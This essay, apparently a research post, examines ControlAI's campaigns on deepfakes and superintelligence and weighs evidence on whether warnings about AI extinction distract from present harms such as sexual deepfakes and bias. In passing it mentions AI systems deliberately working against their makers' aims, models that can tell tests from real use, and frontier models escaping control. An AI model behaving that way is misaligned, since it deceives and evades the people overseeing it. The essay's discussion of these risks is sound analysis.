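Sam Gregory, who works on deepfakes and human rights, told the Carnegie Council (2024) that headlines in 2018 predicted deepfakes would disrupt elections, and that similar headlines were appearing in 2024. His slogan was "Prepare, Don't Panic". If campaigners keep predicting a disaster that doesn't happen, people may stop listening to them on other subjects too.

A writer on a forum for effective altruists asked why convincing political deepfakes were so rare when plenty of people had the motive and the tools to make them. Arguments about existential risk often assume that once enough people can get a dangerous technology, someone will use it to do great damage. The writer wondered whether the rarity of these deepfakes meant that this reasoning was wrong. Another member replied that society already had reasonable defences against fake images, having lived with Photoshop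 for decades, but has none like them against home-made bioweapons.

The reply is good, but most of the public will never read it. The anecdote concerns political deepfakes, though. Predictions about sexual deepfakes have held up well, and after Grok it would be hard to call them overblown.

### ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes

ControlAI is the best test case because it has asked the same parliaments for help with both deepfakes and frontier risk. Its first campaigns, in late 2023, concerned Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the EU's AI Act. From December 2023 to June 2024, it campaigned against deepfakes.

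*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024) sets out the full proposal. It describes a deepfake supply chain that begins with a small number of companies and ends with anyone who has a computer. British law punished people at the end of the chain who shared sexual deepfakes. ControlAI wanted liability at every stage, including for the developers of AI models and the companies that rent out computing power.

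ControlAI says in its *Campaign against Deepfakes* that it won the public support of 64 British legislators, including members of both Houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It also drafted bills for Britain and the United States and led a coalition of organisations, most of which had no connection with AI risk.

In February 2024, during the campaign, the Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch organised an open letter with similar demands. *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain* asked governments to criminalise all deepfake child pornography, punish anyone who knowingly creates or spreads harmful deepfakes, and make AI companies prevent their products from producing them. Over 900 people signed it within days, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio co-signs statement calling for new laws to combat deepfakes* (2024).

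Tong (2024) reports in *'AI godfather', others urge more deepfake regulation in open letter* that Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing racial and gender bias in face recognition, had her name taken off this letter's list of signatories after publication, but doesn't explain why. The removal complicates a common example of the two camps working together, in which Bengio signed for one side and Buolamwini for the other.

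Some evidence of cooperation remains even without Buolamwini. PR Newswire's *More than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter* lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, alongside Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research on harm to its users. Critch and Alondra Nelson had both signed a 2023 statement on AI harms issued by FAccT, one of the main AI ethics conferences.

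The letter doesn't show that cooperation took resources from work on frontier risk. Signing takes a few minutes, and Bengio had already signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. He has continued to warn about catastrophe since.

### The turn to extinction risk

Alfour says ControlAI ran short campaigns at first partly to get funding started. It later raised enough money for a long campaign on superintelligence. It tried the usual methods of policy groups, found it hard to tell whether they had achieved anything, and then adopted what Alfour calls the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff would contact every legislator, explain in a meeting that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask for their public support.

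Policy experts told ControlAI that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction, and some recommended raising current issues instead. Alfour thinks the results proved them wrong. By February 2026, 112 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement, and the House of Lords had held two debates on the subject within a month.

The two campaigns differed in most ways besides their subject, so the gap between 112 and 64 does not show that extinction was the better subject.

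| | Deepfakes | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2023 to June 2024 | Late 2024 to February 2026 |
| British legislators who signed | 64 | 112 |
| New supporters per month | 9 to 11 | 7 to 8 |
| What they endorsed | A ban on deepfakes, with liability for those who make the technology, create the content or spread it | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems |

The deepfake campaign gained slightly more signatures per month than the superintelligence campaign. This doesn't show that deepfakes are the better subject, because campaigns usually sign up the most willing people first and then slow down. lgonza reports that about three people worked full-time on briefing British politicians about superintelligence, but ControlAI's summary of the deepfake campaign gives no staff numbers, so nobody can compare the effort per signature.

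The requests also differed. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on deepfakes says outright that they "must be banned". Its later *Campaign Statement* on superintelligence says that scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a priority, which a legislator can sign without sharing their fear. The later statement does add that superintelligent systems would compromise national security, but the government had already promised the regulation the statement asks for.

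One critic of Alfour counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112, about one in nineteen MPs. The critic noted that 33 MPs had signed a motion that same month about the dangers of chatbots to children and other vulnerable people, and suspected that a fair number of MPs will sign almost anything critical of AI. The critic looked up five of the MPs who had signed and found one speech about superintelligence. The others had said nothing relevant, or had talked about deepfakes, Grok or the climate effects of data centres.

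lgonza is more impressed, and ranks ControlAI's recruitment at or near the top among nine British campaigns. (lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, and declares this.) By May 2026 the total had reached 125. But lgonza says that ControlAI began the campaign with no parliamentary contacts, which is hard to square with the 64 legislators who had publicly backed it a few months before.

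### Who signed both statements

ControlAI's website lists 63 supporters of the deepfake statement, and 22 of them (35%) also appear on the superintelligence list. lgonza calculates that about 9% of all British legislators have signed the superintelligence statement, so the deepfake supporters were about four times as likely to sign it as legislators in general.

The true difference is larger, because at least a dozen of the deepfake supporters left the House of Commons at the July 2024 general election and couldn't sign as MPs.

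This is evidence against the idea that an easier request satisfies legislators. If backing a deepfake ban had made them feel they had done their part on AI, they should have been less willing to sign the second statement. Some did more than sign. In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had supported the deepfake campaign, introduced a bill written by ControlAI to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who had also supported both campaigns, called for an international prohibition in an article for the defence think tank RUSI, describing it as something on which "all governments should be able to agree" (Browne, 2026).

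The overlap doesn't prove the deepfake campaign helped, though. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones had worked on technology regulation for years and might have signed both statements regardless of which came first. ControlAI may also have approached its old supporters first.

Canada gives a rough idea of how lobbying on superintelligence goes without a deepfake campaign first. ControlAI's deepfake campaign had concentrated on Britain, and its one employee in Canada went straight to superintelligence in July 2025. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing over 135 Canadian lawmakers, with more than 40 now publicly supporting ControlAI's statement, or about 30 supporters for every 100 briefed. In Britain, about half of those briefed went on to sign, according to Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*. The earlier campaign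 might explain some of the gap, but so might the more demanding Canadian request, which is for a ban on superintelligence.

Britain has not yet passed the law either campaign wanted. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, and the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

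### Was the deepfake campaign misleading?

When Alfour published this account, some people in the AI safety community criticized ControlAI's past campaign against deepfakes. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many of them write, called it misleading. Habryka thought it greatly exaggerated the problem, picked statistics to alarm people and offered hardly any arguments. Habryka also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because its real aim was to slow down AI. Another critic was glad the group had dropped the subject because, in this critic's view, campaigns on current issues often involve some dishonest scaremongering.

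Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. The page that Habryka criticised was for the general public, and the detailed arguments were in a separate report. Alfour restated the main ones: that deepfakes make identity theft and scams much easier, that most people find pornography made without consent abhorrent, and that the tools need so little material that private individuals are at risk as well as celebrities. Alfour also asked Habryka how serious ControlAI had claimed the problem was, and in what words.

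Habryka's complaint about the statistics has some merit. ControlAI said on its policy page that sexual deepfakes had increased by over 400% between 2022 and 2023 and deepfake fraud by 3,000%. Such percentages mean little without a starting figure, since an increase from 10 cases to 310 is also 3,000%. The 400% figure comes from the same source as the claim that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and both measure videos, not victims.

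The policy page also said that no laws effectively limited the creation and circulation of deepfakes. ControlAI was more careful in its own statement for legislators, where it accepted that existing law slowed the sharing of sexual images.

The broader charge that deepfakes weren't a serious problem looks weaker now than it might have in 2024. ControlAI warned the public that anyone with internet access could make a deepfake of any person from a single photograph. Two years later, users of X were using Grok to make such deepfakes.

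Habryka offered to show that substantially regulating AI because of deepfakes would fail a cost-benefit test if AI posed no existential risk. Alfour invited him to make the argument and said it would have been more useful during the campaign. The offer raises the question of whether someone who didn't care about superintelligence would have had reason to support the proposal.

Deepfakes alone seem to justify much of ControlAI's proposal, since the Grok scandal was enough to make European politicians put a similar duty on the makers of image generators. But the proposal also made companies that rent out computing power liable. That is a heavy burden to impose for preventing deepfakes, because a nudify app can run on modest hardware and the owner of a data centre seldom knows what its customers are generating. It is far more useful against superintelligence, which would probably need enormous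 data centres, so this part of the proposal seems to have been shaped by that aim.

### Campaigning on one harm for the sake of another

Suppose a group wants to remove all cars from a city and starts by campaigning for lower speed limits near schools. Its larger aim doesn't make the campaign dishonest, provided that lower limits would save children and the group admits the aim to anyone who asks. The campaign would be dishonest if the group inflated the number of children killed or hid a clause in the law that would make driving impossible.

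People close to ControlAI were open about their larger aim. Connor Leahy runs Conjecture, an AI safety company where ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, also worked. In January 2024, a month into the campaign, TIME published an interview with Leahy under the headline *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*. Leahy said "we can start with just deepfakes" because the position was so popular. He argued that society would need the same kind of liability, covering the whole supply chain, to deal with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people). He also called for an international limit on the computing power used in AI experiments, and described both proposals as first steps.

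Anyone who read that interview knew the strategy, but a legislator who read only the campaign statement would have learned about sexual imagery, fraud and threats to democracy and seen no mention of extinction. ControlAI may well have raised extinction in meetings, since Alfour says the group talked about it, among other things, throughout this period.

Two months before the campaign began, Leahy and Alfour (2023) had themselves criticised AI safety researchers who privately thought that AI development should stop but gave more prominence to milder views in public. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they said that this misdirected everyone else. By that strict standard, a group that fears extinction most of all shouldn't ask for signatures on a statement that leaves extinction out.

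The campaign was mostly honest by the ordinary, looser standard. Political groups often promote a popular measure because they hope it will lead to another, and this deceives nobody if the measure is worth having anyway. But Alfour now seems to favour the stricter rule, and cites the deepfake campaign as an example of what ControlAI no longer does.

Campaigning by proxy also affects the people whose harm the campaign takes up first. An actors' union or a women's rights group may join a coalition expecting the partnership to last for years. When ControlAI moved on from deepfakes in 2024, victims of sexual deepfakes lost an organisation that had found 64 supporters for their cause in about six months. Coalition partners can plan for such a departure only if they know from the start that the organisation's main concern is something else.

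### Starting with harms people recognise

Other campaigners favour the opposite of Alfour's strategy. A technology founder who is new to the field argued on an effective altruism forum in 2026 that campaigners should start with harms people already recognise, because warnings about extinction don't get the public to act. The main evidence is a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran with 3,467 adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

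The founder also points out that around 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk. A petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures. A measure prompted by a narrow harm can also become broader. In Britain, public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager whom Instagram had shown harmful content, contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than teenagers and Instagram.

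ControlAI's results don't contradict this. ControlAI persuaded legislators one at a time in private meetings, while the Social Change Lab studied what moves ordinary people who have just read something. A campaign could reasonably talk about extinction to legislators and data centres to the public.

The weak point in the founder's plan is the step from the first harm to frontier risk. People who object to a data centre because of its water use may be satisfied when the company builds it elsewhere. One reader told the founder that extinction risk was massively overblown, and that a movement about visible harms was worth joining but one about extinction was not. That reader would strengthen the coalition at first but might leave when it turned to superintelligence. The founder admits that nobody has shown that a narrow cause reliably leads to rules for frontier AI, and calls this the claim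 most worth testing.

### How to test the diversion claim

Several experiments have tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about present harms. They don't test the diversion claim, which is about whether attention to present harms draws it away from frontier risk, and there is no reason to assume that the two effects are the same. Someone who reads that companies can't control their most powerful systems may well conclude that those systems will also be biased. Someone who reads about a nudify app may conclude that the trouble with AI is a few bad customers, and that a filter would solve it. Findings about worry also may not apply to research time, because people can worry about both problems at once but a researcher can't work full-time on both.

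ControlAI or a similar group could test the effect on legislators fairly cheaply. It would take 200 legislators who haven't supported either cause and randomly choose 100 to get a briefing on deepfakes and a request to back a ban, then a briefing on superintelligence some months later. The other 100 would get only the superintelligence briefing. If about half of the second group signed the superintelligence statement, as in Britain so far, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. Detecting a smaller effect would require more legislators. ControlAI has already held over 160 meetings in Britain, so the scale is realistic.

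Funders could use records they already have to test whether grants for work on present harms draw researchers away from frontier risk. Suppose a foundation pays for every project on present harms that its reviewers score at 70 or above. Applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably much alike, but only the latter got the money. If many of those who narrowly missed a grant were working on frontier risk five years later, and few of those who narrowly won one were, the grants had drawn people away from it. If those who missed out mostly went into other subjects, the grants had drawn few researchers away from frontier risk.

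To test for political hostility, researchers could show legislators' staff a bill on testing frontier models, add a section on discrimination to half the copies, and ask the staff whether they would recommend the bill. To test the effect on trust, researchers could remind some participants of failed predictions about deepfakes and elections, then ask all participants how seriously they take warnings about loss of control.

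The trial with legislators would need to run for years, because signing commits them to little. The important outcome for frontier risk is whether those who first backed a deepfake ban later vote for a bill like Sobel's when their own party's leaders oppose it.

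## Whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms

Some people argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention, money and expertise away from the harms AI already causes. People held this view before the open letters of 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, experts worried that stories about superintelligence might distract the public from pressing current issues.

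Talk of extinction could take attention from present harms for some people but not others. Newspaper readers can worry about both extinction and sexual deepfakes, but the organisers of a two-day summit have to leave some topics out. The best evidence is about readers, while most of the critics' complaints are about summits, legislators and companies.

### What the critics say

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two complaints in *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial. One is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens calls to regulate them. The other is that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

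In the same month, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru told a digital rights conference that the extinction narrative was a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. That October, Joy Buolamwini objected that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and legislators' attention away from existing ones.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that the focus on extinction by AI takes attention from other threats to humanity (such as nuclear war), the benefits of AI, and the harms it is causing now. They begin with a Buddhist story about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They also argue that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead the ethical debate about AI, because they profit from AI. They ask for extinction to be discussed alongside these other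 subjects, not dropped.

Jecker and colleagues don't measure whether talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. They cite a 2023 poll of 1,600 scientists in which 58% said that AI tools could entrench bias, which suggests that scientists were still concerned about bias in the year of the extinction statement. The poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is little evidence of what legislators were paying attention to. People trying to draw attention to neglected harms can evidently overlook sexual deepfakes too, since the paper's own list of present harms includes only algorithmic bias, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy.

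Richards and colleagues, who want extinction to be lower on the public agenda, are among the few critics to suggest how talk of it might distract people from other problems. In their account, people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. But they mostly feared neglect of problems outside AI, such as climate change and pandemics.

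The suspicion about motives applies to both sides. Nick Clegg of Meta and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, have also complained about the attention given to speculative dangers. A company might talk about the distant future because it sells biased software, or dismiss catastrophic risk because it builds powerful models and wants to avoid regulation. These possible motives don't show whether attention has shifted away from present harms, which requires evidence about attention itself.

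Price and Connelly (2023) responded to the editorial in *Nature and the Machines*, arguing that it was absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once. They added that the dangers are connected. If algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones are worsening a mental health crisis, for example, society will be less able to deal with every other threat. This is a good reply on behalf of newspaper readers, but it doesn't help summit organisers much, because they have limited time to divide between topics.

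### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics mostly made the distraction claim in interviews and opinion pieces, and tried to state it carefully enough to test. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. Their version runs:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
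2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not shown. Money could go to both kinds of problem |
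| Executives dominate the debate | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not. They already had power and money | Yes, potentially |
| Companies talk about future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they played down current harms |
| Politicians legislate about future AI | Recent evidence suggests otherwise | The evidence contradicts it | In principle |

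They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention and resources aren't always fixed. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to remove prejudiced material from the training data, which might do nothing about existential risk. Overall, they conclude that the claims about distraction are "largely unsupported".

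That seems right about the evidence critics had offered, but some of the counter-evidence is weak too. Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians don't focus on future AI, citing California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk and signed several on deepfakes. But the state's legislature had already spent time on the vetoed bill, SB 1047, and passed it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) uses the same bill as an example of how much policy interest existential risk attracts. The legislature did pass bills on both subjects in the same year, and again in 2025.

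Their evidence about companies has a similar problem. They note that Google's chief executive called Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that companies care about present embarrassments to their brand, but not that they care as much about people who never used the product, such as a woman depicted in a sexual deepfake.

The reconstruction also makes the critics' argument harder to defend than necessary, because it combines four effects into one premise when critics need only one. Present harms could lose attention if executives used talk of extinction to take over policy debates, even with investment and legislation unchanged.

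### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

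Each experiment randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

Participants then rated different outcomes of AI on how far AI could cause them (capability), how probable they were within ten years (likelihood), and how significant they would be if they happened (impact). If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should give immediate risks lower ratings.

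The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction about three would seem to be confirmed by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
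|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
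| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. They didn't think AI less capable of causing immediate harm, and in Study 1 they thought it more capable of that too. In Study 3, every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate risks would matter less if they happened, as the distraction claim predicts. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but missing it so narrowly is a poor reason to ignore the result. A better reason is that answers to the same question rose slightly in Study 3.

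Study 3 leaves some doubt, because its reported p-value implies that the true effect there could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The two studies' results also differ by more than chance would easily explain. It might matter that half the people in Study 2 were British, or that each participant there rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all of them. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a slight distraction.

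The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the results. Hoes and Gilardi's more careful wording, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, fits them better.

### What headlines can't show

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, but the critics were complaining about months of coverage. By 2024 all the participants, including the group that read no headlines, had also lived through a year of public warnings about extinction. The experiments therefore measured the effect of a few more headlines on people who had probably seen many already. If the 2023 coverage had reduced their concern about bias, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

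Participants could also give every risk a ten, so they didn't have to choose between risks as legislators, funders and laboratories do. Those groups could move money or staff from one problem to the other and still answer Hoes and Gilardi's questionnaire the same way.

The experiments are relevant to politics because politicians would lose a reason to act on present harms if warnings about extinction made voters care less about them. The warnings don't seem to have that effect, at least in the short run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and the choice of experts.

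### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, complained in 2023 that both sides asserted their views on the distraction claim without checking them. Grunewald then collected five kinds of evidence and acknowledged that each was weak by itself. Swoboda and colleagues partly rely on this evidence.

In policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of warnings about extinction but still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who had worried that legislators' attention would shift, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. President Trump later revoked the order, but legislators have continued to pass laws on present harms, including the Take It Down Act and the EU's ban on nudify tools.

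Grunewald also analysed Google searches from January 2022 onwards, using a model that adjusted for general interest in AI. The figures below show how much searches for each topic changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally vary. The changes are also in standard deviations, with 95% ranges in brackets.

- Algorithmic bias: +0.2 (−0.03 to 0.39)
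- AI ethics: −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02)
- Copyright: −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10)
- Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded: +0.3 (0.06 to 0.49)
- Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype: +0.4 (0.20 to 0.59)

Grunewald concluded that copyright was the only present harm in which public interest might have fallen. But the range for "AI ethics" also lies entirely below zero, so the model shows a small loss there as well. Both results are weak evidence. Most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI, and the model assumes that no outside event affected several of these topics at once, which Grunewald admitted was unrealistic. Searches for AI ethics were also higher after the wave of warnings than before it. Grunewald did not include deepfakes among the topics.

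The third kind of evidence was Twitter follower counts. People known for their work on present harms gained followers faster during and after the spring of 2023, with sudden jumps for Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal. This fits the idea that attention to one danger of AI spills over to others. It could also mean that journalists wanted someone to quote against the extinction statement, in which case the new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in present harms.

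Grants are the fourth and most concrete kind of evidence. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to the institute Gebru founded rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have made some of these decisions before the warnings had much effect. The foundations behind Humanity AI have since promised far larger sums, partly for work on present harms. But according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the Future of Life Institute alone has received over $600 million for work on existential risk.

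Grunewald's last comparison was with the environment. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, but climate change gets most of the headlines. Deaths from air pollution have still fallen as a share of all deaths over the past three decades. Grunewald pointed out that climate change could have been a distraction anyway, because the air might otherwise have become even cleaner. All five kinds of evidence have this limitation. They show that attention to present harms didn't fall in absolute terms, but not how much attention those harms would have had without warnings about extinction.

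Grunewald came to think the whole discussion mattered less than the size of the risks. If AI has a real chance of killing everyone, then paying attention to that risk isn't a distraction, even if another subject gets less attention. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) restates the distraction claim, and its argument depends heavily on how large the risks are. It calls the discussion of existential risk speculative because developments such as strategic misalignment, in which an AI system deliberately works against its makers' aims, had not appeared. That position is harder to defend now that Bengio and colleagues report models that can tell tests from real use.

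### What newspapers cover

News coverage measures public attention more directly than follower counts do. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 English-language news articles about negative effects of AI, from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the articles into categories, and an article could fall into several.

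Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of the articles. Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6%, and risks to legal and other rights in 32.9%. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13%, nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risks. Content safety, which includes sexual images made without consent, appeared in 8.3%, but this category also covers child abuse material, hate speech and instructions for building weapons.

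The sorting was rough because the model's categories often differed from the human coders'. The sample also left out paywalled articles, and an average over almost three years can't show whether coverage of bias fell in the summer of 2023. Still, the errors would have to be very large for extinction to have been the main subject of news about AI's dangers.

News coverage of a harm doesn't always help the people its critics are worried about, either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content more often than left-leaning ones did (36% of articles against 25%). Some of those articles were about Gemini's pictures of the founding fathers or chatbots' supposed hostility to conservatives, and such coverage does little for a job applicant rejected by biased software.

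### Narayanan's change of mind

In May 2023 Narayanan wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. They questioned whether extinction by AI was as urgent as a continuing pandemic or the threat of nuclear war. They argued that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should shut down their data centres at once.

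Two years later, when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, Narayanan praised it and wrote, "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He explained that he had already changed his mind more than a year before it appeared and had said so in talks and podcasts.

Narayanan separates two versions of the worry. The first, which the experiments tested, is that people who hear about extinction care less about other harms. The second is that groups campaigning on extinction gain influence over policy at the expense of groups campaigning on present harms. He thinks events haven't supported the second version either, because the two sets of groups have often benefited from each other.

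His change of mind carries some weight because he gained nothing obvious from it and still disagrees with the view behind the most alarming forecasts. But his evidence about the second version is a list of examples, and nobody has studied campaign groups as carefully as Hoes and Gilardi studied readers.

### Who sets the agenda

Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 is the best example for people who still believe that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down bias or misinformation, but thought existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Grunewald found this reasonable, arguing that a summit on the environment would also put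 climate change ahead of litter.

Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024) are more critical of the summit in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories. A substantial number of the papers covered bias and discrimination. In their view, researchers had studied present harms, but governments at the summit and in a parallel G7 process gave priority to speculative catastrophes and didn't discuss that research. They call this difference a "visibility gap".

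The subject of a meeting also affects who gets invited. The people who know most about whether a frontier model could escape control work for the companies that build such models, or study them with the companies' permission. For a meeting about sexual deepfakes, the organisers would want to hear from helpline staff, police officers and women depicted in the images. An agenda centred on catastrophe therefore gives companies a larger role, whether or not anyone intends it.

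Summit invitations seem to favour companies. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes that a core group of countries should negotiate agreements on advanced AI with the major AI companies as observers. It suggests side events and working groups for civil society, as at the French summit. Other institutions are more balanced. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies and about 30 civil society bodies among their reviewers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. However, none of the civil society bodies appears to specialise in image-based sexual abuse.

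It is less clear that talk of extinction causes the companies' influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who know little about a new technology ask the dominant companies to explain it, and so risk regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they are meant to control. But the public demands that start this process are about fairness and privacy as well as safety, and a legislator who knows nothing about hiring software will probably ask the companies that sell it. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that policymakers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, also blames the concentration of power in a few companies for the choice of which risks count, and that power would remain if people stopped talking about extinction.

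Campaigners may have lost influence for another reason. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), they were in a good position when governments began to discuss regulation in late 2022. Companies and campaigners agreed that AI needed guardrails against the riskiest uses, but disagreed about which uses those were. Companies and governments later withdrew from setting the agenda jointly, which left the campaigners isolated. This account still partly supports the critics, because rules aimed at the riskiest uses left ordinary commercial activity, such as software that ranks job applicants, largely unchecked.

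A related worry is that a focus on AI safety limits what campaigners feel able to ask for. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares AI safety to prison reform, in which people who couldn't challenge punishment itself ended up arguing about whether officials administered it fairly. Similarly, activists who object to how AI companies collect data or treat workers might be left discussing only how to audit the models. But auditors could check a model for bias as easily as for dangerous abilities, so this objection applies more to a narrow idea of regulation than to talk of extinction.

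*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that academics, rather than politicians, led the Swedish debate after ChatGPT's release, so companies don't set the agenda everywhere.

The claim that talk of extinction draws institutions' attention away from present harms fits sexual deepfakes worse than any other such harm. When Grok began producing images on X that undressed women, governments opened investigations within days, at a time when ControlAI was also briefing British legislators about extinction. The claim fits bias better, because Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its work and the EU postponed its rules on hiring software, but talk of extinction had no obvious part in either decision.

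To test the institutional version properly, researchers would have to compare the programmes, guest lists and minutes of summits and parliamentary committees from before and after May 2023, and count how much time each harm got and who spoke about it. If the time for bias fell as the time for extinction rose, while the time for other technology subjects held steady, the critics would have a much stronger case. Organisers who are worried about this could act before the results are in, because they can invite the director of a deepfake helpline and still keep loss of control on the programme.

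## Whether preventing deepfake abuse also helps prevent catastrophe

If one safeguard stopped both sexual deepfakes and catastrophes, funders wouldn't have to choose between the two problems, but the overlap would have to be large to change their decision. Suppose again that a million dollars saves the equivalent of 100 healthy years when spent on deepfake work and 32,000 when spent on frontier research. If deepfake work also did 1% as much against catastrophe as frontier research does, it would save another 320 years. That is about three times its direct benefit, but the total would still be only 420 years. If frontier research saves only 27 years, deepfake work saves more even without any overlap.

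Overlap therefore matters most when the two options are already close in value. If half the benefit carried over, deepfake work would be the better choice whenever frontier research saved fewer than 200 years. The share that carries over depends on the safeguard.

### Training data and filters

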